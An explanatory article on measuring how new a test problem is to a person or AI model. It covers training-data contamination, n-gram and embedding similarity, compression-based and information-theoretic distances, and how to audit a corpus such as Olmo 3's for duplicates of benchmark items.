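# Measuring how new a test problem is to the person or model solving it

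## What makes a problem new to a solver

The novelty of a test problem is how much it differs from everything the person or model solving it has seen before. Novelty matters when a test score is used as evidence of reasoning, because someone who has practised a question, or another with the same solution, can answer it from memory and get the same score as if they had worked it out. Teachers have long had to allow for this with pupils who drill past papers. Researchers who test AI models have the same problem on a larger scale, because developers train those models on text from across the internet, including exam questions.

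Suppose a pupil has practised one problem, finding how many handshakes take place when 12 people each shake hands once with everyone else. Each person shakes 11 hands, which makes 132, but this counts every handshake twice, so the answer is 66. In the test, the pupil has to find how many matches take place when 12 teams each play each other once. The steps and the answer are the same, because a match is a pair of teams just as a handshake is a pair of people. The next problem is to find how many diagonals a 12-sided polygon has. A diagonal joins two corners that are not neighbours. The 12 corners form 66 pairs, but 12 of those pairs are sides of the polygon, so there are 66 − 12 = 54 diagonals.

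A *solver* is any person or AI model taking a test, such as the pupil here. An *item* is a single test problem, and a *benchmark* is a fixed set of items for comparing solvers. *Exposure* is everything the solver has read, practised or trained on before the test. *Surface distance* is how much an item's wording and setting differ from those of earlier problems, and *method distance* is how much the steps or ideas needed to solve it differ from those in earlier solutions. The tournament question has some surface distance from the handshake question but practically no method distance. The diagonal question has more surface distance and also needs one added step, removing the sides.

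Method distance is hard to measure even in so small a case. The pupil could also reason that each corner has diagonals to 9 others, that 12 × 9 = 108, and that half of 108 is 54. This solution needs no subtraction at the end and is just the old procedure with 9 in place of 11. So the distance depends on which solution is considered. It also depends on direction. A pupil who had practised diagonals by subtraction would already have counted the 66 pairs as one of the steps, and would need nothing new for handshakes.

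### New to one solver, old to another

Mathematics educators define a problem relative to the solver. Foster (2023), in *Problem solving in the mathematics curriculum*, uses the word only for tasks that the student does not already have a method for solving. Multiplying two 2-digit numbers, for example, is a problem until the student learns long multiplication, after which it is routine.

*Creative and conceptual challenges in mathematical problem solving* (Jäder, 2022) comes close to defining method distance. Jäder defines a "creative challenge" as the gap between what a student has experienced and what a workable method requires. He filmed twelve Swedish upper-secondary students at work and interviewed them afterwards. One task showed two circles, one above the other, in a rectangle 3 cm high and 2 cm wide, and the students needed the diameter of the smaller circle. They could all be expected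 to know how to find a circle's area. Seven had trouble because they first had to see that the larger circle's diameter, which the figure gave as a horizontal width, was also a vertical height, leaving 3 − 2 = 1 cm for the smaller circle. They had to combine familiar ideas in a way that was new to them. The sample was small and select, since teachers recommended the students partly for their ability to explain themselves, but the study does identify which step was new to each student.

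When the solver is a machine, its developer's experience matters too. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, separates situations that an AI system has not met from situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. If a developer writes the handshake formula into a program, the program's success on its first tournament question is partly the developer's.

A problem is therefore novel only relative to a particular solver. The diagonal question can be new to a twelve-year-old but familiar to a language model, and mathematicians have had a general formula for it for centuries. A research question may have no published solution and still closely resemble one that a specialist solved last year and never wrote up.

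### Novelty and difficulty

Newness and difficulty are different properties, although new problems are often hard. The diagonal question is new to the handshake pupil but takes perhaps a minute. Foster gives the product of two 5-digit numbers as an example of the opposite case. Anyone who knows long multiplication knows exactly what to do, but may still find the work slow and get it wrong. Foster adds that if both numbers are 11,111, a student may drop the routine and look for a pattern in the repeated digits (the answer is 123,454,321), which turns the multiplication from a routine exercise into a problem.

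An experiment that makes a task newer can also make it harder. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tried to make ordinary programming tasks new to language models by changing the programming language. The easiest of its 80 tasks are as simple as adding two whole numbers, and the best models solved all 80 in Python or JavaScript. In five obscure languages, which have between 340 and more than 60,000 times fewer public code repositories than Python, the best scores ran from about 0 to 11%. This gap doesn't measure the effect of novelty alone, because the inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose (one of them, Brainfuck, has eight commands and a strip of memory cells), so changing the language also made the tasks harder.

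In a follow-up study, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let models edit files, run their code as often as they liked and submit up to three answers per task. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 99.7% of the tasks across four of the five languages. On the same Brainfuck tasks, its score rose from 2.5%, when it had only the documentation and one attempt, to 98.8%. The strongest models often wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code, which let them work in a familiar language. When the researchers forbade this, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 Brainfuck tasks out of 80 to 29. The original low scores therefore reflected the lack of tools as well as the strangeness of the languages.

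Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to a clean separation in *VeRA*. They had a language model turn existing mathematics problems into small programs that produce new versions with the same computation but different numbers, names or wording. They then tested 16 models on the originals and the new versions. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, AIME is an American high-school competition, and Beyond-AIME is a less-used set at least as hard as AIME.

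| Benchmark | Hard for these models | Widely circulated | Score on originals | Score on fresh versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | no | yes | 94.85% | 95.20% |
| Beyond-AIME | yes | much less | 58.34% | 57.30% |
| AIME 2025 | yes | yes, for a shorter time | 79.21% | 72.13% |
| AIME 2024 | yes | yes | 84.46% | 70.25% |

Scores barely fell on problems that were only difficult or only widely circulated. They fell clearly only on the AIME problems, and more for the older year. Cheng and colleagues had no access to the training data, so they infer familiarity from the models' behaviour, and each AIME year has only 30 problems. Individual failures are still informative. In one, a model reused a division into cases that stopped at four, which was right for the original numbers but wrong for the new ones. The problem's writer would say the method had not changed, but the shortcut that worked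 on the original no longer did.

### Training data, duplicates and contamination

What counts as exposure for a language model depends on how developers make it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the process roughly as follows. Developers collect an enormous number of examples from across the internet, then clean and filter them. In pre-training, the model processes this material, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts its *weights*, the strengths of the connections between its processing units. In post-training, developers refine the model with smaller, more specialised sets of examples and by rewarding good outputs, such as correct answers in mathematics. The finished model retains what it learned from a given page in its weights, mixed with the effects of all the other pages, and has no separate copy of the text to consult.

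A model's *corpus* is the text its developers train it on, though the word can also mean the literature against which someone checks an item. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the sizes for Olmo 3, an *open-data model* (one whose developers publish the training data). Pre-training used 5.93 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), an intermediate stage 150 billion, and post-training 45 billion. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need more than 30,000 years to read the pre-training text. The smaller stages deserve at least as much attention, because developers aim them at particular skills. For instance, the post-training data of another open model include synthetic questions based on GSM8K's training set. This is a legitimate use of a training set, but it also brings the model nearer to GSM8K's test items.

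An earlier text can match an item in more than one way. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) defines an *exact duplicate* as training text that contains the item word for word, apart from formatting. A *semantic duplicate* words the problem differently, but learning to solve it is enough to solve the item. The tournament question is a semantic duplicate of the handshake question, but the diagonal question is not, because someone who has learned only to count handshakes still lacks a step needed to solve it.

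In one real pair, the test item comes from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, and asks for a function that flattens a nested list (a list with further lists inside it). The benchmark's solution keeps a list of the pieces it still has to process, while the matching text in Olmo 3's corpus contains a function that calls itself on each inner list. The two programs share few lines, but a solver who has learned either one can do the exercise. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers had filtered the intermediate-stage data, where this match turned up, with a new method for removing test material. Such pairs are common enough in real corpora to matter, and filters that compare strings of words mostly miss them.

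*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or their duplicates, in a model's training data, and it is "soft" when the duplicates are semantic. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) also include cases where the item never leaked but the documents behind it did, such as a private genetics test that its writers based on published case reports. In their view, prior access is contamination only when it lets the solver reach the score by some means other than the ability the test is supposed to measure. This seems right, and it excludes ordinary teaching. Practice on the handshake problem is preparation for a test of whether pupils can count pairs, but it spoils a test of whether they can find the method unaided.

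### A matter of degree

None of these definitions gives a natural point at which an item becomes new. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, argue for tests in which no item is too similar to anything the model has encountered, "for some definition of *similar* and some measure of *too close*". They picture a ring around every training example that no test item may cross, but someone still has to choose how wide the ring should be.

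At the research level, *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, by the mathematician Terence Tao (2026), lists "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature" among the facts about AI results that announcements frequently leave out, along with the number of attempts, the amount of human help and the computing cost. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the range that Tao's phrase covers. At one end, the model reproduces a solution already in the literature. Towards the other, it applies or recombines known results in ways that can amount to proper research. Most human mathematics also consists of recombination, so relying on it does not discredit a solution, but a reader would want to know where in the range the solution falls.

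Readers of AI test results seldom find out whether the test was contaminated. Angulo and colleagues had two coders review 41 documents that report or discuss such results, and none of the documents addressed all five kinds of contamination they listed. The coders agreed only weakly on many individual judgments, so the audit's detailed percentages are less reliable than its overall finding.

### Three ways to establish novelty

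The most direct method is to search the material the solver has seen. Spiesberger and colleagues chose Olmo 3 for their main experiments because its training corpus is open to inspection. For a pupil, the material would be textbooks and old homework. A search helps decide whether to trust an existing score and, if not, which items to set aside. It requires access to the records, which outsiders lack for most commercial models.

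Asking experts suits a different purpose, deciding whether a solution deserves credit as a new idea. Journal editors have to decide this, as does anyone choosing research problems for a benchmark. Experts can recognise an old technique in new notation when a text search would miss it, but they are slow and they disagree. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous open problem may be solved by a small tweak that everyone had missed, and that experts can take considerable time to tell such a tweak from a significant idea. Bloom, who picked their 68 problems from 652 open ones, calls the selection "a very personal and subjective judgement".

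A tester who must compare several solvers but cannot find out what each has seen, as when choosing between two commercial models, can instead build items that none of them can have seen. Testers usually do this by keeping items secret, using items dated after training ended, or generating fresh items with a program. The research-level First Proof project relies on unpublished results. Sculley and colleagues favour a strict rule under which a test counts as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model. Even perfect secrecy does not rule out a new item on an old template, which is on Angulo and colleagues' list. If a teacher writes a new question asking how many handshakes take place when 25 diplomats all shake hands with one another, no solver will have seen it, but any solver who remembers the method will answer 300.

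## Choosing a measure of distance

To measure surface distance or method distance, a tester has to decide what to compare. Words are the easiest to compare, but the tester can learn little about method from them. Solutions are much more informative, but no computer can calculate the distance between two solutions under its most general definition.

### Shared word sequences

An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words. The n-gram overlap between an item and an earlier text is the share of the item's n-grams that also occur in that text:

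overlap = (n-grams of the item that occur in the earlier text) ÷ (all n-grams of the item)

Suppose the pupil has practised "How many handshakes take place when 12 people each shake hands once with everyone else?" and the test asks "How many matches take place when 12 teams each play each other once?" With n = 3, the test question contains 11 three-word sequences, from "how many matches" to "each other once". Only "take place when" and "place when 12" also occur in the practised question, so the overlap is 2/11, or 18%. With n = 13, the whole test question is one sequence, which the practised question does not contain, so the overlap is zero.

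We can change the handshake question by making the 12 people six couples and adding "except their partner" to the end. The new question shares 13 of its 16 three-word sequences with the old one, an overlap of 81%. But each person now shakes 10 hands instead of 11, so the answer is 60. By this measure, the question with a changed method is much closer to the practised one than the question with an identical method is.

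The same failure occurs on real data. OpenAI used 13-word sequences to look for test material in the training data of GPT-3, its 2020 language model. Spiesberger and colleagues applied that rule to the semantic duplicates they had found in Olmo 3's corpus. It removed only 0.10% of the pairs for MBPP and 6.09% of those for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. Shorter sequences catch more paraphrases but also more coincidences, since many unrelated school mathematics problems contain phrases like "how many". N-gram overlap works very well for exact duplicates. It takes little computation, anyone can check a match by eye, and two long problems hardly ever match word for word by chance.

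### Embeddings and their baselines

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text. A neural network produces it, after training that gives texts of similar meaning similar lists. *Cosine similarity* is a score, at most 1, for how closely two embeddings a and b point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The length of an embedding is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. An embedding with only three numbers might measure how much a text concerns pair-counting, people and sport. If the handshake question is (3, 4, 0) and the tournament question is (3, 0, 4), both have length 5, and their similarity is 9/25 = 0.36. A question about how many plates 12 guests need might be (0, 5, 0), which has a similarity of 20/25 = 0.80 with the handshake question. The plates question scores higher because it shares the handshake question's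 setting, even though it has nothing to do with pairs. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers without such clear labels, so nobody can simply drop the number for people and keep the one for pairs.

Mathematical notation makes this worse, because a small change of symbols can greatly change the meaning. Wen, Zainal and colleagues (2026), in *MathNet*, a collection of more than 30,000 olympiad problems, report that embedding models often place x² + y² = 1 closer to x + y = 1 than to √(a² + b²) = 1, an equivalent equation in other letters. Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, used the MathNet data to match 500 competition problems with disguised equivalents among 117,088 texts. Under the heaviest disguise, neither of their two embedding models ever ranked the right text first. One model ranked it in the first ten in 55% of cases and the other in 21%. In one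 example, a copy of the problem with a single inequality sign reversed scored 0.860, while a true equivalent with renamed variables came fourth with 0.821.

MathNet included such near-copies on purpose, so an ordinary corpus should produce fewer of these mistakes. But a tester might change one condition in a familiar problem to catch a solver who answers from memory, and cosine similarity would mark the changed problem as old.

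A raw similarity score also needs a baseline. In *A self-evolving multi-role collaborative framework with fine-grained difficulty guidance*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models write school mathematics problems and compared each with a bank of 3,160 existing ones. They used BERTScore, which compares two texts through the embeddings of their individual words. For one model, the closest match in the bank scored 0.861 on average. Sun and colleagues consider a value around 0.86 ordinary for texts in the same field, though without that baseline it would look like near-copying. Mathematics problems share a vocabulary, and embeddings of this type point in a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated texts get high scores. Their most original system scored 0.844, a smaller difference than one would expect between copying and invention.

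One remedy is to rescale. *BERTScore* (2019), the paper that introduced the measure, subtracts the average score b of a million random sentence pairs and stretches what remains:

rescaled score = (R − b) ÷ (1 − b)

Suppose, for illustration, that random sentences average 0.80 and unrelated school problems average 0.85. A raw score R of 0.86 becomes 0.06/0.20 = 0.30 if the tester uses the first figure as b, but only 0.01/0.15 ≈ 0.07 with the second. Pairs of unrelated mathematics problems are the better baseline for measuring novelty within mathematics, because a score measured against random sentences mostly reflects that both texts are about mathematics.

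In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) define the novelty of a model's output as the smallest cosine distance, 1 − cos, between the output and any document in the corpus. Because raw scores vary with the length and field of a text, they divide each similarity by the median similarity for human writing of the same kind that was not in the corpus. A result of 1 means that the output resembles the corpus about as closely as new human writing does. A tester could calibrate test problems in the same way, using problems that a person has recently written from scratch.

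A high similarity score doesn't prove that two problems are duplicates, however the score is calibrated. Among the candidate pairs that Spiesberger and colleagues checked, almost none were duplicates at the low end of the similarity range, and 60–85% were duplicates above a cosine of 0.8. A high score is therefore a good reason to read the two problems side by side.

### Whether one solution is enough for the other

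A person who reads both problems can apply the definition of a semantic duplicate by asking whether learning to solve the earlier problem would be enough to solve the new one. The answers don't always match word overlap. In the examples so far, some pairs that meet the definition share few words, and some that don't meet it share many.

| Test question | Three-word sequences shared with the handshake question | Is the handshake solution enough? |
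|---|---|---|
| Matches between 12 teams | 2 of 11 | yes |
| Handshakes between 12 people, skipping partners | 13 of 16 | no, one step changes |
| Diagonals of a 12-sided polygon | 0 of 6 | no, one step is missing |

This functional test is stricter than similarity of topic but looser than mathematical equivalence. Wen and colleagues distinguish *invariance* (the same problem in another form), *resonance* (a shared idea or proof strategy) and *affinity* (only a shared subject). They give the equations 4ˣ + 6ˣ = 9ˣ and (2/3)ˣ + (3/2)ˣ = 5/2 as an example of invariance, but these are different problems with different solutions. Substituting t = (3/2)ˣ turns the first into t² − t − 1 = 0 and the second into 2t² − 5t + 2 = 0. A student who has learned to make that substitution and solve the quadratic can do both, so they are duplicates by the functional test.

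The test is weak because "enough" depends on the solver. A professional mathematician needs no help to get from handshakes to diagonals, while a struggling pupil may not get from handshakes to tournaments. The answer therefore depends on what an imagined solver could do after learning the earlier problem thoroughly and adding nothing of their own. People and LLM judges (language models that rate or classify) have to guess this, and their guesses will differ.

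A yes-or-no answer also hides how much is missing. To get a graded measure, a tester can write out the moves in each solution and count those that the earlier one lacks:

method distance = (moves in the item's solution that the earlier solution lacks) ÷ (all moves in the item's solution)

Solving the handshake question takes two moves, counting each pair from both ends and halving. Solving the diagonal question by subtraction takes the same two moves and then removes the sides. One of its three moves is therefore new, so its distance from the handshake question is 1/3. In the other direction the distance is 0, because the diagonal question uses both of the handshake question's moves. *SABER-Math* (2026), a benchmark for mathematical search, includes a more elaborate version of this comparison. A language model is told to read two problems with their solutions, list three to ten key moves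 in each solution, summarise the main argument of each, and then compare the two profiles, ignoring wording and story.

This is the most direct practical way to measure method distance, but the result depends on which solution the tester supplies. If the tester uses the solution to the diagonal question that needs no subtraction, the distance falls from 1/3 to 0. The result also depends on how finely the tester splits solutions into moves, since "count the pairs" could be one move or two.

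### Measures for a whole benchmark

Sometimes the question is whether a whole benchmark differs from earlier ones. Garg, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSynth*, a method for generating programming problems, define the novelty of a new set as its *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from an old one. With p as the distribution of the old problems and q as that of the new ones, and with problems sorted into a few kinds, the formula is

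KL(q‖p) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Suppose the old set is 70% algebra, 20% geometry and 10% counting, so p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the new set has q = (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). The three terms are 0.1 × ln(1/7) = −0.195, 0.2 × ln 1 = 0 and 0.7 × ln 7 = 1.362. They add up to about 1.17 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. A set with the same mixture as the old one would score 0. If the old set had no counting problems, the result would be infinite.

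The score measures only the mixture of topics, not whether any single problem is new. Suppose the old set has 1,000 problems, of which 100 are about counting. Copying 70 of those counting problems, 20 geometry problems and 10 algebra problems from it would produce a new set with a novelty of 1.17 nats, though every problem would be an exact duplicate. Conversely, a set with the old mixture of topics scores 0 even if each problem needs an idea that nobody has used before.

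Garg and colleagues work with embeddings, which aren't sorted into categories that can be counted, so they estimate the divergence from distances. For each new problem, they compare the distances to its fourth-nearest neighbours in the old and new sets. They then average the logarithm of the ratio over the new problems. This is finer than counting problems in three topics, but it still misses copies, because an exact duplicate in the old set becomes the nearest neighbour and hardly changes the distance to the fourth.

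Their checks on known sets gave the results a programmer would expect. HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises much like MBPP, had low novelty relative to MBPP, and harder collections had high novelty. When they compared part of a collection with the whole of it, the estimate was negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence. They treat only the relative order of the scores as meaningful, and readers should too.

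A test can also be new because it combines familiar parts in new ways. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, call the parts *atoms* and the combinations *compounds*. Suppose a model trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" It can then be tested on "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", which recombine the names, verbs and question patterns from training.

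They measure both kinds of difference with one formula, in which p is now the distribution in the training set and q that in the test:

divergence = 1 − Σ pᵢ^α qᵢ^(1−α)

Keysers and colleagues set α = 0.5 for atoms, which emphasizes how closely the frequencies match. For compounds they set α = 0.1, because it matters more whether a combination occurred in training at all than how often. For the mixtures above, with p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), q = (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and α = 0.1, the sum is about 0.90 and the divergence only 0.10, since training included every kind. In the film example, atom divergence is 0 because the question patterns and verbs are equally common in both sets, and compound divergence is 1 because no pairing of pattern and verb occurs in both. On a larger set of questions about films and companies, they kept atom divergence at 0.02 and raised compound divergence to about 0.70. A random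 division of the same questions gave 0 for both.

Compound divergence captures something that the other measures miss, and it matches what Jäder's students found hard, which was combining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. But it requires a complete list of the parts. Keysers and colleagues had one because they generated every question from a grammar of 443 rules. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) extends the method to questions that no such grammar produced, and relaxes the condition on atoms so that each need only appear at least once in training. Olympiad problems have no agreed list of atoms, and the method does not cover a problem that needs a new atom. The formula also covers only the training set that the tester supplies. If a model was trained on internet text beforehand, that text may already have contained the combinations.

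### The length of the missing part

Algorithmic information theory offers a definition of method distance that needs no list of parts. It measures the information in a string of symbols s by its *algorithmic complexity* H(s), the length of the shortest program that prints s. The conditional complexity H(s|t) is the length of the shortest program that prints s given t as input. Let t be everything the solver has seen. The smallest H(s|t) over all correct solutions s is then the number of bits the solver still has to supply.

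If a full solution is already in the corpus, a program can point to it. Picking out one position among the 5.93 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pre-training text takes about 43 bits, however long the solution is. The bare answer to the handshake question, 66, takes only 7 bits to write down, fewer than pointing to it would take. The measure therefore has to be applied to the solution, not to the answer or the text of the problem. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) similarly argues that the complexity of the solution determines a problem's difficulty.

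The *normalized information distance* compares two strings directly:

distance = max{H(x|y), H(y|x)} ÷ max{H(x), H(y)}

Suppose, with invented figures, that the shortest handshake solution x takes 80 bits and the diagonal solution y takes 100. A program needs 25 more bits to produce y from x, but only 5 to produce x from y. The distance is 25/100 = 0.25. According to *The similarity metric*, which develops this measure, it is universal among a wide class of normalized distances that includes all the computable ones. Roughly, if two strings are close under any of those distances, they are also close under this one.

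In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet uses the same ingredients but keeps the direction. The *generalization difficulty* from one task to another is

H(new solution | old solution) ÷ H(new solution)

With the same figures, the difficulty is 25/100 = 0.25 going from handshakes to diagonals and 5/80 ≈ 0.06 going back. Chollet describes this in words as the fraction of the new solution that the old one explains, but his formula gives the fraction left unexplained, so a value of 0 means that nothing new is needed.

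For a solver that learns from examples, Chollet replaces the old solution with the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training examples. This can give odd results. In one of his illustrations, the training points on a line are −0.75, labelled false, and 0.15, labelled true. The shortest rule is "true if x is above 0", which fails on the test point, −0.1, because its label is true. A solver that had stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right, since −0.1 is 0.25 from the true point and 0.65 from the false one. Chollet accepts this because preparing for an uncertain future requires a longer program. But the measure therefore starts from what a solver would have kept if it stored as little as possible, and a real pupil or model usually remembers much more. A second version of the formula adds the solver's initial state as an input,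 so that whatever the developer built in counts as already known.

None of these quantities is computable. Suppose a program could calculate H for any string. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order and print the first whose H exceeds a million bits. That program would be far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction, because no program that short can print that string. A tester can find a short program for a solution but can't in general prove that no shorter one exists.

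The values also depend on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for counting pairs, the handshake solution needs almost no code. Chollet notes that changing the language changes H by at most a constant. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on his paper, argues that this is still a problem if generalization difficulty is meant to be independent of the machine. The objection is serious for school problems, because the constant may be larger than the solutions. For example, adding 50 bits to the numerator and denominator of 25/100 gives 75/150, which doubles the difficulty.

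The usual stand-in is a file compressor. With C(x) as the compressed size of x and C(xy) as that of the two texts joined together, *The Google Similarity Distance* gives the *normalized compression distance* as

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) ÷ max{C(x), C(y)}

If two solutions compress to 100 and 120 bytes, and to 150 when joined, the distance is (150 − 100)/120, or 0.42. *Normalized Web Distance and Word Similarity* (2009) says that substituting compressed size for complexity takes "a leap of faith", since compressed size is only an upper bound on complexity. The bound is loose here because a compressor such as gzip saves space by finding repeated strings of characters. Applied to the handshake and tournament questions, it would find "take place when 12" but miss that both require counting pairs. This common substitute is therefore close to n-gram overlap, even though the ideal measure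 it approximates is the most abstract of all.

### Inside or outside the training data

Researchers often describe a novel problem as one that lies outside the training data. The *convex hull* seems to make this description exact. It is the smallest region without dents that contains all the points in a set. On a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A new item inside the hull of the training data would count as interpolation, and one outside it as extrapolation.

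Even in two dimensions, the convex hull is a poor guide to how far a point is from the training data. If the training points are (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), then (3, 3) is inside the hull but more than 4 units from the nearest training point, while (10.1, 0) is outside the hull but only 0.1 units from one.

In high dimensions, almost every new point falls outside the convex hull of the training points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem that for points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions, this becomes almost certain as d grows unless the number of training points exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d. That threshold is about 51 points for d = 20 and 11 trillion for d = 100, which is nearly twice the number of tokens in Olmo 3's pre-training text. The embeddings that Garg and colleagues start from have 768 dimensions.

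Real data behaved similarly, although they are not spread evenly through a ball. Balestriero and colleagues tested ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, using embeddings from a trained image-recognition network. When they used 10 of the 512 dimensions, 90% of the test images lay inside the hull of a million training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 dimensions and 1% with 30. Such networks classify most of these test images correctly, so being outside the hull doesn't make an image hard or unfamiliar.

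Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that networks represent images internally in a space with few dimensions, where most test images do fall inside the hull. He still concluded that being inside the hull doesn't seem to be the relevant criterion. The two results are compatible because the tester's choice of space determines whether nearly all items count as novel or most count as old. In either case, the hull doesn't separate items that have a near-copy in the training data from items that don't.

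### One near match, many, or several partial ones

A new problem's distances from all the problems a solver has seen have to be combined into one score. The most common way is to use the distance to the nearest match. *Supporting Assessment of Novelty of Design Problems Using Concept of Problem SAPPhIRE* (Singh and Chakrabarti, 2024) applies this to engineering. It compares three current problems, all ways that users said an electric kettle spills, with two past spilling problems found in patents. The comparison is made at several levels, from the parts involved to the physical effect, and each current problem's score is the lowest of its average distances from the past ones. The scores were 0.55, 0.65 and 0.70, and the paper's scale counts 0.7 or more as highly novel. The third problem reaches that level only because its score was rounded up from 0.698, which illustrates why such cut-offs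 should not be given much weight.

Taking the minimum distance makes sense because one duplicate is enough to spoil an item, however different the rest of the corpus is. But this works only if the distance measure reliably places duplicates closest. The text with the highest cosine similarity was a duplicate for only 28.4% of CodeForces problems, while Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one duplicate among the 100 most similar texts for 75.9%. A tester who checks only the closest text will therefore mistake many duplicated items for new ones.

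The number of near matches also matters, because one similar problem among trillions of words may leave little trace in a model, while several hundred amount to practice. Singh and Chakrabarti describe an older formula for the originality of an idea, 1 − n/m, where n of the m ideas in a collection are similar to it. They object that the result depends on the size of the collection. With 50 near matches among 1,000 problems, the formula gives 0.95. Adding 9,000 unrelated problems raises the result to 0.995, although the solver has had the same amount of practice. The count n avoids this problem because it stays at 50.

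Partial matches are harder to deal with. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) compares scores that count every word of an item that is part of a match with a score that counts only the longest match. If a match must be at least two words long, the tournament question shares "how many" and "take place when 12" with the handshake question. Together they cover 6 of the tournament question's 13 words, or 46%, while the longest match covers 4, or 31%. The gap can be much wider when an item is compared with a whole corpus, because the matches may come from different documents.

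The same applies to methods. A pupil may have counted handshakes in one lesson and subtracted the unwanted cases from a total in another. The two lessons together cover every move in the diagonal question, though the nearest single problem lacks one of them. If the moves are small enough, coverage is always complete, since every proof consists of moves that someone has made before. The nearest functional match matters most for deciding whether an old answer could have been reused, and the tester should look for it among many candidates. To show that a solver combined ideas in a new way, the tester needs coverage as well, and has to establish that the solver had met the parts and that no single earlier problem had already combined them.

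## Searching training data for similar problems

A *similarity audit* is a search of a corpus for the closest earlier problems to each test item, followed by a judgment of each match. The auditor has to:

1. obtain the corpus, or a random sample if the whole is too large
2. cut the text into chunks short enough to embed
3. embed the chunks and the test items
4. retrieve the chunks closest to each item
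5. judge whether each of these chunks is a duplicate, usually with a language model
6. compare some of the judge's answers with human labels
7. report how many items have a duplicate, with the error rates of the judge

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made early use of this combination of embeddings and a judge, having GPT-4 compare test items with the most similar training texts. They found reworded versions of 31 of HumanEval's 164 exercises in a 4 GB portion of The Stack, a collection of computer code. They also found a reworded problem within MATH, a set of competition problems. The test set includes "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" and the training set includes "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?"

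Spiesberger and colleagues carried out a much larger search on Olmo 3.

### Sampling and cutting up the corpus

Olmo 3's pre-training text takes up about 6 terabytes, which was too much for Spiesberger and colleagues to embed in full. They searched a random 1% of the pre-training and intermediate-stage text, leaving out the data for training on very long documents. They also searched all of the post-training data, which contains about 2 million prompts with answers, 260,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer, and 169,000 tasks for reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for good answers.

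Their program kept the sample representative by sorting the text by source and topic (web pages about art and science, for example) and drawing from each group in proportion to its size. This is right for estimating how common duplicates are in the whole corpus. An auditor who only wants to know whether a programming exercise has any duplicate would do better to take more text from code repositories and programming forums.

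A 1% sample misses most rare duplicates. If a corpus contains d duplicates of an item, the chance that none of them is in the sample is about 0.99^d. That is 99% for one duplicate, 90% for ten and 37% for a hundred. It takes about 300 duplicates for the chance to fall below 5%. Finding nothing in the pre-training sample is therefore weak evidence that an item is new.

Spiesberger and colleagues kept chunks of 50 to 2,048 tokens. The position of the cuts matters, because a cut can separate a problem from its solution. Davydov and colleagues tested how the position affects search, using 9,518 web documents. They took a sentence from near the middle of each document, moved the cuts in steps of 50 tokens, and checked whether a search for the sentence still ranked the chunk containing it first among the document's chunks. It usually did, but the chunk ranked about one place lower on average when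 the sentence was at the very end of the chunk. Each search was easy because it covered at most 14 chunks, so the effect could be larger in a real corpus. Davydov and colleagues reduced the risk by overlapping neighbouring chunks by 50 tokens.

### How many matches to check

Spiesberger and colleagues compared each of the 257 MBPP exercises and 468 CodeForces problems with roughly 350 million chunks, which makes about 250 billion pairs. A computer can calculate that many cosine similarities, but a judge that took one second per pair would need about 8,000 years. An auditor therefore uses similarity to draw up a shortlist, and the judge reads only the shortlisted pairs.

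In one study, researchers took the 0.1% of chunks in each dataset that were most similar to each item and had a judge read either the closest 100 or a random 100 of them. Reading the closest 100 is better for checking whether an item has any duplicate, while reading a random 100 helps estimate how common duplicates are among these chunks.

For CodeForces, lengthening the shortlist from one text to 100 raised the share of problems with a known duplicate from 28.4% to 75.9%. For MBPP, the closest text alone was a duplicate for 90% of the exercises, and the full search found a duplicate for every exercise. The closest text is probably a duplicate more often for MBPP because its exercises are short and standard (one is to compute the volume of a sphere), while a CodeForces problem also includes a story and a page of input rules, which affect the embedding. In some of their searches, Yang and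 colleagues had GPT-4 read only the closest text, so the percentages from those searches are probably too low.

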